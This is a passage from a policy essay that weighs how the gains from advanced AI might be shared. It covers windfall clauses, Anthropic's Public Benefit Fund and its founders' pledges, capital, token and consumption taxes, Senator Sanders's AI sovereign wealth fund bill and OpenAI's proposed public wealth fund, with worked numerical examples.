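Less visible ways of avoiding payment may be the bigger problem. A signatory could book its profits in a sister company that never signed. O'Keefe and colleagues propose calculating the payment from the accounts of the whole corporate group, or writing the contract to cover every affiliate. Either approach should prevent simple transfers, but neither covers profits earned by an unrelated business, such as the chip supplier.

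Reinvestment is a wider gap, because an AI company can always lower its profit by spending more. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic has about $900 billion in multi-year commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. The company has ordinary business reasons for that spending. But a firm that spent all its revenue on renting data centres and training its next model would owe nothing under a windfall clause, even if it had taken over half the world's software industry. Its shareholders would still get rich from the rising share price.

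A stricter clause could count some of this spending as profit, but the signatory would then fall behind competitors that were free to reinvest everything, which O'Keefe and colleagues wanted to avoid. I don't expect any definition of profit to solve this. A promise of shares is a more natural answer, since shares gain value whether the company pays out its earnings or spends them.

The last part of the design is who receives the money and distributes it. O'Keefe and colleagues want distributors who spend it effectively, resist improper influence and look legitimate to the public. They also want AI companies to be comfortable with the arrangement, because otherwise none will sign. These aims conflict, since a company will be most comfortable with a distributor it can influence.

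### Would a clause calm a race?

A company that knows it must share the profits from powerful AI may be less desperate to develop it first. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) studied this in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* by adding a voluntary clause to an existing model of competition, in which firms feel pressure to release powerful AI before it is safe. In the model, firms gained from joining in a wide range of scenarios and joined more often when the competition was more dangerous. They rarely wanted to withdraw, even after learning how capable their rivals were.

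An example with invented numbers shows how sharing can slow a race. Two evenly matched firms compete for a prize worth 100. If both are careful, each wins half the time and has an expected gain of 50. If only one firm skips its safety tests, it wins 70% of the time, but one in five of its wins ends in a disaster that leaves both firms with nothing. Its expected gain is then 56, so it skips the tests.

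If the winner must pass 30 of its prize to the loser, two careful firms still expect 50 each. A firm that skips its tests wins safely 56% of the time and keeps 70, and it loses 30% of the time and receives 30. It therefore expects about 48, so being careful becomes the better choice. The transfer has to exceed about 23 to have this effect, and under the illustrative brackets a firm would not give away that large a share of its profits until it earned about $14 trillion a year.

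The example also depends on the loser getting something it wants. A windfall clause sends the money to the public, so a rival that loses the race gains only to the extent that it cares about the public or the causes the money supports. The model's encouraging results therefore provide little evidence about a clause that lets the winner pick the causes.

In *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* (2023), Larks, a pseudonymous writer on the EA Forum, argues that the clause would mainly benefit the managers of AI firms, who would gain influence over money that ordinary corporate governance would have sent to shareholders. In Larks's view, this would concentrate power and give the people who decide how fast to build AI more to gain.

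A chief executive who owns 2% of a firm that earns $5 trillion has a $100 billion share of the profit before tax. Under the illustrative brackets, the firm gives away $771 billion, which reduces his share by about $15 billion. If he has the main say over where the donation goes, he controls several times more money than he would without the clause. A man who cares about curing diseases or settling Mars, and who already has more than he can spend, might work a good deal harder to direct $771 billion to those goals than to earn another $100 billion for himself.

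The best reply is for the contract to name an independent distributor in advance and fix how it must use the money, so that the chief executive has nothing extra to direct. O'Keefe and colleagues already asked for protection against improper influence, so the objection applies most strongly to a badly written clause. A common distributor for all signatories would go further, because the donated money would reach the same people whichever firm won, and nobody would need to win to get it to them.

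I find this convincing, but it relies on firms accepting terms that remove most of the pleasure of giving. Larks's worry seems more realistic to me for any promise that a company designs for itself.

### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

No leading AI company has adopted a windfall clause like the one proposed in 2020. OpenAI capped its investors' returns but later dropped the cap. The closest arrangement in operation is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which the company announced on 18 October 2026, a month before it sold shares to the public.

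Anthropic said the fund might make large donations to ordinary charities or pay specific groups directly, such as workers hurt by AI. The company added that its existing $200 million commitment to study and address AI's effects on jobs might not be enough. The fund will not use any of its shares to pay for lobbying or political giving in any country.

The details come from Anthropic's registration statement of 26 October, which Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) compares with the announcement. Token Runner discloses that it is built with Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic put 846,840,960 shares into the fund, 5% of its total on 30 June including options and similar claims. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the $83 offer price and about $75 billion at the close of trading on 20 November, when Zinner puts the price at $88.91.

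The announcement made the gift subject to stockholder approval. Eight days later, the registration statement recorded the shares as already contributed and did not mention a vote. It is unclear whether stockholders voted in between.

The board may add up to another 2% of the company to the fund each time the share price climbs 50% above the previous milestone, starting from the offer price. The first milestone is therefore $124.50 a share. The third is about $280, which would value Anthropic at around $5 trillion and could take the fund to roughly 11% of the company. The price must have closed above the threshold on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days, so a brief spike doesn't count. Share price is a more sensible measure than total value, which a company can raise just by selling more shares. But the board has no duty to add anything, even if every milestone is met.

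The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose this over a charity because a company can switch more easily between kinds of giving. But this structure means the fund is not independent of Anthropic. Until the board approves another structure, it decides who gets what and may donate or sell the shares. The fund also gives the public no say in how Anthropic behaves, because its shares are Class N, which have the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but almost no votes.

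The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects four of the company's seven directors. All shareholders together elect the other three, and the seven founders control 50.1% of that vote. So the people who choose most of the fund's overseers do not profit from the company, which partly answers Larks. Still, the directors' first job is to oversee Anthropic, and the fund's beneficiaries have no part in choosing them.

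| | Illustrative windfall clause | Anthropic's fund |
|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | Yearly profit above 0.1% of gross world product | Nothing more; the fund already has its first shares |
| How much | 1%, 20% or 50% of the profit in each bracket | 5% of shares, plus up to 2% at each price milestone |
| Must it grow? | Yes, under the contract | No, the board may refuse |
| Who spends the money | An outside distributor | Anthropic's board, for now |
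| Who could sue for payment | The distributor | Nobody outside the company, on the terms known so far |
| Who benefits | People across the world | Undecided |

The fund is plainly better than the clause in one respect, because it exists and already holds something valuable. A clause signed today would bring in nothing from Anthropic for years. If the company someday paid 21% of its profit in tax and distributed the rest to shareholders, a 5% holding would collect more than the illustrative clause at any profit below about $1.4 trillion a year. The clause would raise more in the extreme case it was meant for. At a profit of $5 trillion, it would raise $771 billion, while a 5% holding would receive just under $200 billion and an 11% holding about $435 billion.

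Shares also lose value when the company does badly, so the fund would shrink in a crash. This is less of a problem if the aim is to share a windfall, because the windfall would shrink too, but it is a more serious problem for a charity that has hired staff based on the share price.

The fund may also give its overseers a reason to want faster growth. Anthropic says it is giving the public the equity that technology companies often give their executives in escalating share awards. An award that grows with the share price encourages the people who value it to push the price up. Directors who care about the fund's causes may have some of the same incentive, though they cannot spend the money on themselves. Strict rules about the recipients would weaken that incentive, but Anthropic has not yet published any. Sultan and Shah report in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*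 that it promised more details on governance in the coming months, along with a report on its progress towards its mission.

That report will need careful reading, because experts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* think the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. The fund's terms would let the board give nothing in a bad year.

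### The founders' pledges and the employee match

Anthropic says roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good, and the fund accounts for only a quarter of that. Much of the rest comes from the seven founders, who have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) values that pledge at $112 billion at the offer price, or between 7% and 8% of the company. Employees and the company's matching programme would account for the remainder. About half the staff take part, and Anthropic adds Class N shares for every share an employee gives. The programme cost the company $541 million in 2025.

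These gifts differ from a windfall clause because the founders and employees are giving away their own property, and each of them chooses where it goes. Larks's objection has less force here, since the founders would control this wealth with or without the pledge. But the pledge still leaves seven people to decide how to spend a sum larger than the fund, and the causes they like may have little to do with the workers and countries that AI leaves worse off.

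Pledges by rich individuals also have a patchy record. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told AsiaOne that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects donors from the AI industry to move with more urgency than earlier ones. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that the valuations of leading American AI companies could lead to an extra $37 billion or more in giving each year, if people do what they intend. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027.

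## Taxes on AI and capital, paid out to everyone

Every firm subject to a tax has to pay it, at a rate it knows in advance, whereas Anthropic's board can decline to add shares to its fund and a company can refuse to sign the windfall clause.

Governments also know how to run taxes. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, point out that companies already file returns and tax offices already audit them, whereas most other ways of regulating AI need new inspectors and new tests. In the US, the Senate can pass a tax bill with a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most other bills need 60 votes.

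Existing taxes fall mainly on work, and AI may shrink the share of income that work earns. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, the economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026) calculate the most that a tax on wages could raise. As a share of output it is (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)), where α is the capital share and ε measures how much less people work when the tax takes more of their pay. If ε is 0.5, a country with a labour share of 60% could raise at most 46% of its output from wages. With a labour share of 20%, the maximum would be 18%, and raising that much would take a tax rate of 91%. Even if output had doubled in the meantime, the most the government could collect would be less than before.

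### What a capital tax can do

Suppose output is 100, of which 60 goes to wages and 40 to owners of capital. The bottom 90% of people earn 60% of all wages and 10% of all capital income, so they receive 36 + 4 = 40. AI then doubles output to 200, and the labour share drops from 60% to 20%. If the bottom 90% still earn the same shares of wages and capital income, they receive 24 + 16 = 40, so they gain nothing from the extra output.

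The government now taxes all capital income at 30% and divides the 48 in revenue equally among everyone. The bottom 90% receive 43.2 of it and pay 4.8 of the tax.

| | Before AI | After AI, no tax | After AI, 30% capital tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Bottom 90%: wages | 36 | 24 | 24 |
| Bottom 90%: capital income after tax | 4 | 16 | 11.2 |
| Bottom 90%: equal payment | 0 | 0 | 43.2 |
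| **Bottom 90%: total** | **40** | **40** | **78.4** |
| **Top 10%: total** | **60** | **160** | **121.6** |

The tax almost doubles the income of the bottom 90%, and the top 10% still have twice what they had before AI. A rate of 31.25% would give the bottom 90% exactly the 40% share of income they started with. A 30% tax on wages, paid out the same way, would raise their income only to 43.6.

The gain to the bottom 90% is the tax rate times total capital income times the gap between their share of the population and their share of capital income, or 0.3 × 160 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 38.4. The gain is larger when ownership is more unequal, and it would be zero if the bottom 90% owned 90% of the capital.

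This money would be a universal basic income if it were paid out every year. Growiec and colleagues report that trials have generally found improved wellbeing and small effects on how much people work, though no country has adopted a basic income permanently. The trials also provide little evidence about the effects of a payment this large, or of one that everyone expects to last for life. Some economists would rather pay people only if they work. Korinek and Lockwood cite earlier research by Korinek that supports such a condition only where work brings benefits that people ignore when deciding whether to take a job, such as social contact or political stability.

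Growiec and colleagues stress that a basic income has to grow with the economy. A payment fixed at 43.2 would fall from 22% of the economy to 11% as the economy grew from 200 to 400. They would tie the payment to capital income, and they expect the owners of capital to lobby for it to grow more slowly. Rawls's objection to the welfare state also applies, because the bottom 90% would depend every year on a transfer that other people have reasons to cut.

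### Which income to tax

The example treats all capital income alike, but a government could tax company profits, chips, robots or the use of AI models, and these taxes may raise very different amounts. Growiec and colleagues compare such taxes in a simple model. Output comes from physical capital (buildings, machines, robots and compute, meaning the chips and data centres that run AI) and from cognitive work, which directs the machines. The two are complements, like a van and its driver. Cognitive work comes from people, AI or both. In symbols, Y = F(K, G(H, AI)), where Y is output, K is physical capital and H is human cognitive work.

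The division of income depends on how people and AI combine. While AI is only a tool, wages keep a steady share of income. When AI does some essential tasks alone, workers move into the tasks it can't do, and AI's share of income rises for a while before shrinking again. Once AI can do every essential task, nearly all income goes to the owners of physical capital.

Most of the income goes to whatever is scarce. In one simple case the model allows, output is 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/S), where K is physical capital and S is the total amount of cognitive work, human and artificial. With K and S both at 1, output is 1 and each earns half. If AI raises S to 10 while K stays at 1, output rises to only 1.82. Physical capital then earns 91% of it, and cognitive work earns the remaining 9%.

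To see what this does to inequality, leave out AI software, which adds terms of the same form, and write a for the share of income from work and b for the share from capital. Growiec and colleagues measure inequality by the variance of people's incomes relative to the average:

V = a² × V(work) + b² × V(capital) + 2ab × C

V is the variance of total income. V(work) and V(capital) measure how unequally people earn each kind of income, and C measures how far people who earn more from work also earn more from capital. Suppose V(work) is 1, V(capital) is 4 and C is 1. When 60% of income comes from work and the rest from capital, V is 1.48. When only 20% comes from work, V nearly doubles to 2.92. A 30% tax on capital income, paid out equally to everyone, would then lower V to 1.52, because the tax shrinks the differences in capital income and the equal payment adds nothing to the variance.

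The same formula applies to a tax on AI software, but in the model the income share being taxed eventually vanishes. The usual example is a token tax, a charge on each token, the small unit of text or data that an AI model processes. In the early years it may reduce inequality more than a general capital tax, because ownership of AI companies is even more concentrated than ownership of other capital. Later the software becomes so plentiful that it earns very little. If it earned only 10 of the 160 in capital income in the worked example, a 30% tax on that income would lift the bottom 90% from 40 to 42.4. Growiec and colleagues therefore rank the token tax last among the policies they compare, and favour taxing capital, including compute and robots, or spreading its ownership.

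This ranking rests on strong assumptions. Hardware and thinking have to be complements, which is plausible, since AI models can't run without chips. AI's thinking must also grow faster than the hardware, as in the example where S rose tenfold and K did not. If both grew at the same pace, the split between them would stabilize and a token tax would keep its base. Growiec and colleagues assume equal long-run growth in their baseline, which is in tension with their result for transformative AI. They also assume that pay roughly follows contribution, but a company with a lasting monopoly on the best model could charge far more than its software costs to run, however plentiful thinking had become.

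The model also has no timeline. A token tax that raised a lot of money for fifteen years before its revenue declined could be well worth having, especially if the government bought something lasting with the proceeds.

### Bridgewater's token tax

Bridgewater, one of the world's largest hedge funds, has proposed taxing AI use and spending the money on shares in leading AI companies, which it would give to citizens. According to HedgeCo's *Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers on an AI “Token Tax”* (2026), the firm estimates that a 35% levy could raise as much as $600 billion by 2030. Greg Jensen, one of its chief investment officers, prefers giving people shares to a basic income because politicians would have less control over the payments. The idea comes from a paper by Jensen, chief executive Nir Bar Dea and other executives, probably the one that Bridgewater's *Artificial Intelligence* page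 lists under 4 August 2026, with Danny DeBois and Alexa Rozario as co-authors.

The estimate implies very fast growth in AI spending. Raising $600 billion at a 35% tax rate would take about $1.7 trillion of spending. If that is a yearly figure, it is around 25 times Anthropic's current annual revenue. If it is a total for the years up to 2030, spending would have to average a little over $400 billion a year. The tax would also reduce the spending being taxed, because some customers would use less AI at a higher price.

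Bridgewater argues that work done by AI should not have a tax advantage over work done by people, whose employers pay payroll taxes. This is fair, but payroll taxes take about 15% of most American wages, so a 35% rate needs a further argument. Critics doubt that governments could measure AI use accurately enough to tax it, and object that buying AI shares with public money would prop up the industry. Bridgewater would pay the tax itself, though smoother adoption of AI could also help its investments.

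Korinek and Lockwood support a narrower token tax that covers only final use, such as a subscription that someone buys for herself, and exempts businesses, as a value-added tax does. A tax on business use would raise the cost of production, like a tax on electricity for factories. A hospital that reads scans with AI would pay more for each scan, and might keep a slower method that costs more before tax to avoid paying it. The narrower tax does less harm, but it would miss a large part of AI spending and so raise much less than Bridgewater's estimate.

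Gabriel Weinberg, in *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, suggests saving the revenue and deciding later how to support displaced workers. If Growiec and colleagues are right that the tax base will dwindle, that is a good reason to start early. Starting early would help more under Bridgewater's plan, because shares bought while AI software is profitable can still pay dividends after the software stops being profitable, if the companies also own the scarce hardware or have another way to keep earning.

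### Taxing the people who build AI

Profits may be a poor target for taxes at first. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model an economy in which people build AI, and ask which taxes could leave every group of workers at least as well off as before. The model has three kinds of workers. AI can replace some, such as translators and customer-service staff. Others, such as machine-learning engineers, build AI and can also do useful work elsewhere. The rest, such as nurses and teachers, neither build AI nor can be replaced by it.

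As AI improves, the pay of replaceable workers such as the translators falls, because they compete with a product that keeps getting cheaper. The nurses' pay rises in line with total output. The engineers' pay rises faster, because AI companies bid for them against everyone else. If AI companies compete fully, they make no excess profit, so the money to compensate the translators has to come from the engineers.

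How much to tax depends on the goal. Keeping translators at their old standard of living requires a tax on engineers that first rises and later falls, because a smaller share of the engineers' growing income eventually covers the gap. Letting translators share fully in growth requires a tax that keeps rising as AI improves. Under Rawls's difference principle, maintaining translators' old standard of living is not enough whenever a higher tax would leave them better off.

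If one company has a monopoly on AI, it charges more, so firms adopt AI more slowly, fewer people lose work and total output is lower. There is then a profit to tax, but in the early years it is too small to cover the translators' losses. Suppose AI has taken over 2% of translation and its maker earns a 1% margin. If competition from AI has cut every translator's pay by 1%, their combined loss is about fifty times the profit. Jackson and Kanik conclude that the government must tax the people who build AI as well as the profit until AI becomes much more productive, after which a profit tax is enough. They also find that engineers are better off after tax if the government restores competition, either by capping the monopolist's price or by taxing away all of its profit.

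The case for taxing the engineers depends on everyone working the same amount whatever the tax. Real AI researchers can retire early or take a job in another country. The model also has no data centres, so nobody in it grows rich by owning chips. Growiec and colleagues expect hardware to become the bottleneck, while Jackson and Kanik focus on scarce talent. Both could be right at different times, so a government might tax very high salaries now and the ownership of compute later.

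### Will people still invest?

The most serious objection to taxing capital is that people will build less of it. Korinek and Lockwood distinguish the normal return, which investors need before they will invest, from economic rent, which is any return above that. Suppose investors need 8% and a data centre returns 10%. The government could take most of the extra 2% and investors would still build the data centre. If it takes 30% of the whole 10%, investors keep only 7% and will build something else, or nothing.

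Taxing the normal return also penalises people who wait to spend their money. A saver who earns 8% a year turns $100 into about $1,006 over thirty years. A 30% tax on each year's return leaves her with about $513, a little over half as much. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, a government can always replace a tax on the normal return with a tax on consumption and leave nobody worse off. A consumption tax takes the same share of a saver's money whether she spends it now or in thirty years. It is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a single tax on existing wealth, so a 25% consumption tax has the same effect as a 20% tax on both. Korinek and Lockwood expect consumption taxes to become the main source of revenue as wages shrink, with the money paid out equally so that the poor gain overall.

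A consumption tax misses whatever people never spend. An AI founder who reinvests nearly everything will pay little for decades while his company and influence grow. Korinek and Lockwood recommend a direct yearly tax on AI capital if AI systems and a few very rich owners absorb most output without consuming it. They compare this tax to harvesting a growing tree. In their simplest case, the best rate is about 4%, equal to the rate at which people discount the future. If capital returns 20% a year and people care more about evening out their consumption over time, the best rate rises to about 11%. Korinek holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, as *Public finance in the age of AI* discloses, though the company had no input into the analysis.

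Growiec and colleagues prefer capital taxes to consumption taxes because a consumption tax also takes money from wages, which are less concentrated than capital income. They can worry less about deterring investment because their model leaves out how people decide to save. This is the main difference between the two papers, and neither measures how much investment a given tax would deter.

In the worked example, the 30% tax raised the income of the bottom 90% from 40 to 78.4, so output would have to fall by almost half before they were worse off than without it. A one-off loss of that size is hard to imagine, but slower growth could eventually have the same effect. If the tax cut growth from 5% a year to 4%, the bottom 90% would stay ahead for about seventy years. If AI made 20% growth possible and the tax cut it to 15%, they would stay ahead for only about sixteen. The objection is therefore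 stronger if AI greatly speeds up growth, which is also when redistribution is most urgent.

A tax on rents alone would avoid the problem, and governments can approximate one by letting companies deduct the full cost of an investment at once and then taxing everything it earns. Korinek and Lockwood point out that the government would have to share losses as well as gains, which tax offices rarely do, and that a high profit may be the reward for a risk that most investors lost on. If investors expect nine out of ten AI start-ups to fail, a heavy tax on the one that succeeds makes them less willing to fund any of the ten.

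Investors may also react to uncertainty about a tax as much as to its rate. CNA's *Government engagement with AI creates more uncertainty for investors, Bridgewater CIOs warn* reports the firm's July 2026 view that regulation could disrupt spending on AI by lowering returns or just by making them harder to predict. The warning was about regulation, but a tax that Congress threatens every year and never settles could do similar damage, which is a reason to fix the rate early.

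### Avoidance and capital flight

How well a capital tax works depends on how well it measures income. Companies can deduct interest and the falling value of their equipment, and a multinational can book its profits in a subsidiary in a tax haven. Korinek and Lockwood note that fast write-offs combined with interest deductions can push the American tax on a debt-financed investment below zero. A company may also avoid the tax by building its data centre in another country, which would then get the jobs and the electricity demand. Growiec and colleagues think that a capital tax would in many cases need international cooperation, and that without it tax havens would flourish.

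Governments have some ways round this that do not need a treaty. They can tax AI services where the customers live, so that moving the servers does not change the tax. This would also let a country with no AI companies tax the ones it rents from, although the companies may pass the cost on to local customers. Governments can also divide a group's profits for tax according to where it makes its sales, an idea that Growiec and colleagues report for company contributions to a public fund. A third option is to charge before construction. *Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, has governments cap the number of robots and the amount of compute, auction permits to build them and pay the revenue to citizens. A company that must buy a permit before installing a chip has less room to hide the chip's earnings later.

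Land can't move and its supply is fixed, so a tax on its unimproved value doesn't discourage productive activity. But natural resources account for less than 5% of income, and it is hard to value a site separately from the data centre on it. Electricity is easier to measure. Faivre and Cen describe what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, which Virginia lawmakers have approved. Someone still has to decide how much of a data centre's power goes to AI and how much to search or storing photographs, and a company can move the computation somewhere with a lower rate.

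### The same money as a public stake

Some of these problems look different if the public owns part of the capital instead of taxing it. If the public in the earlier economy of 200 held 30% of all capital in non-voting shares, and there were no tax, those shares would earn 30% of 160, or 48. Paid out equally, this would give the bottom 90% 43.2. Private owners would earn 112 on the other 70%, and the bottom 90% would receive a tenth of that, or 11.2. With their wages of 24, they would have 78.4, the same as under the tax. The results match at any tax rate if the public's stake is the same size. If capital earns R, a tax at rate t and a stake of size t both give the public tR and leave private owners (1 − t)R. Without votes, the stake gives the public no more control over companies than the tax does.

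The incomes match only if the state gets the shares for nothing, for example through a gift or a tax payable in shares. If it buys them at the market price, citizens gain only what the shares earn beyond the cost of raising the money.

A 30% tax and a 30% state stake also affect new investment differently. Under the tax, investors pay the whole cost of the next data centre and keep 70% of the income from it. If the state owns 30% as a partner and puts up 30% of the cost, private investors pay 70% and receive 70%, so their rate of return is unchanged and they still build. A tax has the same effect if it lets companies deduct the full cost of an investment at once and refunds them when they make a loss, but an ordinary profit tax does neither in full.

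A profit tax collects money every year that a company reports a profit, but a public fund with non-voting shares gets a dividend only when the directors decide to pay one. The fund can sell some of its shares while it waits, though it then owns less of the company. However, shares give the public a claim on the whole group's profits, including those booked in a tax haven, and the public keeps that claim even if the company moves abroad.

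The last difference is scale. The example gives the public 30% of all capital, including office blocks, farms and shops, whereas most current plans would take shares in a few AI companies. If those companies earned 20 of the 160 in capital income, a 30% stake in them would raise the income of the bottom 90% from 40 to 44.8.

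## Public shareholding: wealth funds and citizen stakes

A 30% public stake in the AI companies raised the income of the bottom 90% so little because those companies earned only a small part of all capital income. Supporters of public shareholding reply that current earnings are a poor measure of what an AI company's owners gain, since the value of their shares can also rise. A 21% tax on Anthropic's current profit of about $7 billion a year would raise about $1.5 billion. If the company's value of over $1 trillion doubled in the same year, a 5% stake would gain over $50 billion.

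A government could raise part of that $50 billion through a profit tax, which would collect a share of the expected profits when they arrived. A shareholder gains earlier but bears the risk that those profits never come.

Shares can also carry votes. Wilkins and Tucker argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026) that the debate is really about whether the public will have any say in how a few companies remake work and public discussion. They note that public bodies own part of Volkswagen and Renault. Governments can already regulate companies by law, so a board seat matters mostly for decisions that no law covers, such as whether to delay a new AI model by a month. A director also hears about such decisions before the company makes them.

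### The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act

Senator Sanders's bill would give the public both the rising value and the votes. Under the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a company owes the tax if it takes in more than $200 million a year from AI business of these kinds:

- large data centres for AI
- chips, servers and networking equipment for those data centres
- developing, distributing or selling an AI model whose training took at least 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold that the Treasury would adjust each year
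- advanced robots

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office describes this as a tax on the largest AI companies, but the threshold is only $200 million in sales, which Anthropic took in roughly every 26 hours in the third quarter of 2026. The tax also applies in full as soon as a company crosses the threshold. A robot maker with sales of $199 million owes nothing, but at $201 million it owes half the company, so its founder would have a good reason to stop growing just below the line. Splitting the business in two would not help, because companies under common control count as one.

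The company pays by issuing new shares, so no cash leaves the business. Suppose it has 100 million shares and its founder owns 20 million of them. It issues another 100 million to the Treasury, which then holds half. The founder's 20 million shares fall from 20% of the company to 10%. If investors value the whole company the same as before, each share is worth half as much.

The Treasury receives half of every class of share, including any with extra votes. A founder whose special shares carry 60% of the votes would be left with 30%, while the public would hold 50%.

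Sanders's office calls this a one-time tax, but the company must also match every share it issues later, including shares for its staff. That makes selling shares an expensive way to raise money. Suppose that after paying the tax, a company worth $1,000 billion sells $10 billion of new shares. It is then worth $1,010 billion, and the public's half has risen from $500 billion to $505 billion, although the public put in nothing. The earlier private owners have lost that $5 billion. If the company had spent $10 billion of its own profits instead, each side would have given up $5 billion in possible dividends. AI companies would therefore rely more on borrowing and retained profits. This would hurt young companies that have no profits to retain, and heavy debts would make any AI company more likely to fail in a downturn.

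Companies with both AI and other businesses would have 90 days to separate them. After the split, the AI business could not own, lend to or share directors with a company outside AI, and a company outside AI could not own it. SpaceX, for example, would have to separate its rockets from its AI models. The rule ensures that the public gets half of the AI business and no part of, say, a grocery chain. It is much harder to apply to a search engine that answers questions with an AI model, because it is hard to say which part of that product is the AI business. Ninety days also seems very short for dividing companies of this size.

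To deter avoidance, the bill would raise what a company owes from 50% to 60% if it hands over too few shares. In most cases, a company that moved its headquarters abroad would still count as American if its old shareholders kept more than half of it or its executives continued to run it from the US.

A new seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would cast the public's votes. The President would nominate the commissioners and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party. One seat would go to a representative of labour, and others to people who know about investment funds, AI, privacy, and public safety or national security. No commissioner could own part of an AI company, have worked for one in the previous two years, or take a job at one for five years afterwards. The Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House would draw up the President's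 lists of candidates. Sanders's office describes these lists as bipartisan, but the bill requires the two leaders to consult the other party's senior committee members about only five of the seven seats.

The commission must manage the fund to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, but the goals do not include high returns. The directors it places on company boards may pursue these goals at the other shareholders' expense, and nobody could sue them for doing so. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block anything that needs a majority, but it would need the support of at least one other shareholder to pass anything.

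One clause may hinder the commission's safety goal. It bars the commission from using its votes in ways that coordinate how rival companies compete, a sensible protection against a state-run cartel. But a common owner could do a great deal for safety by having the leading companies slow down together, and a court could well treat that as coordination.

### The thousand-dollar payment

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at June 2026 valuations and would pay out 5% of its value each year. That comes to $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of about 340 million Americans.

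The bill bars payouts that would force the fund to sell its shares, and Sanders told reporters that the money would come from company dividends, according to Roll Call. For the public to receive $350 billion, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends, because the private owners of the other half of the shares would receive the same amount. If the companies instead paid out 1% of their value each year, each American would receive about $200.

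Many of these companies make no profit. When reporters asked Sanders what would happen if that continued, he replied, "We will see what happens" (Munis, 2026, *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’*). He added that the public would lose nothing, because it would not have paid for the shares. Congress would also have to approve the payout every year, and it could spend the money on health care, education or housing instead of sending cheques.

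Sanders introduced the bill, listed in U.S. Senate records as S. 4825, on 18 June with no cosponsors, and it has not advanced since that month. It will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats won control of the next Congress in November, which improves his chances of a hearing if he reintroduces the bill, but President Trump could still veto it.

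### Did everyone help to build AI?

The bill's case for the public owning half is that AI is a public resource whose value comes from humanity's "collective intelligence", meaning its books, songs, code, research and conversations. Its findings also accuse a few oligarchs of having essentially stolen this work. The use of this work in training is not really in dispute, since a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* from Sanders's office quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying that companies trained their models on the collective experience and knowledge of humanity.

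But nearly every company uses other people's knowledge. A drug maker relies on a century of published chemistry, and a bridge builder relies on Newton's mathematics. If using earlier generations' knowledge gave the public a claim to half the business, the public would own half of nearly every company.

The argument is stronger when it rests on copying. The drug maker's chemists read the papers, whereas an AI company copies millions of works, usually without asking, and then sells a product that competes with the people who wrote them. This distinguishes the companies that train large models from most other businesses, but it doesn't justify the whole bill, which would also take half of a company that makes network cables for data centres and has never copied a book. A developer that had paid for every text in its training data would also owe just as much as one that had paid for none.

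The argument also supports paying different people from those the bill would pay. If companies took work from particular authors, those authors have the strongest claim, and they could seek compensation through the courts or licensing fees. Even Nozick's theory has a rule for correcting past violations, but it would return the value to the people who lost it. If the claim instead belongs to all of humanity, the bill would leave out most of the people who have one, because it would pay only Americans and most people live outside the US. A Nigerian journalist whose articles helped to train a model would get nothing.

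The figure of 50% is harder still to justify. A large model needs data, chips, engineers and investors' money, and would be worthless if any one were missing. Each contributor can therefore claim credit for the whole value, and these claims add up to 400%. An equal split would give the public half if everyone else counts as one contributor, or a quarter if all four count separately. How a company made the model doesn't determine which split is right. The 50% figure makes more sense as a means of control, since half is the smallest share that can always block a vote, and stopping harmful decisions is one of Sanders's stated aims.

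Tad DeHaven, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, also objects to the phrase "public resource". In Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, he contrasts the bill with the funds of Norway and Alaska, which invest money from resources that their governments already owned or controlled. No government owned the internet's text in that way.

Someone who agrees with Rawls can support wide ownership without the argument from collective knowledge. If company law and copyright are public rules, lawmakers may change them because wide ownership makes society fairer, whoever wrote the training data. That reasoning would apply equally to banks and oil companies, so the only special reason to start with AI is the size of the fortunes involved.

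### OpenAI's smaller offer

OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in a paper on 6 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The fund would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth, including people who own no shares. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the paper's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", and the paper does not specify the fund's size. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants to 14 independent projects to test and develop such ideas.

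*OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had privately discussed giving the government 5% of its shares, worth $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion. Under the proposal, the other leading American AI companies would each put 5% into the same fund. The talks had gone on for more than a year and were still "conceptual", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake*. By early December neither OpenAI nor the White House had announced an agreement.

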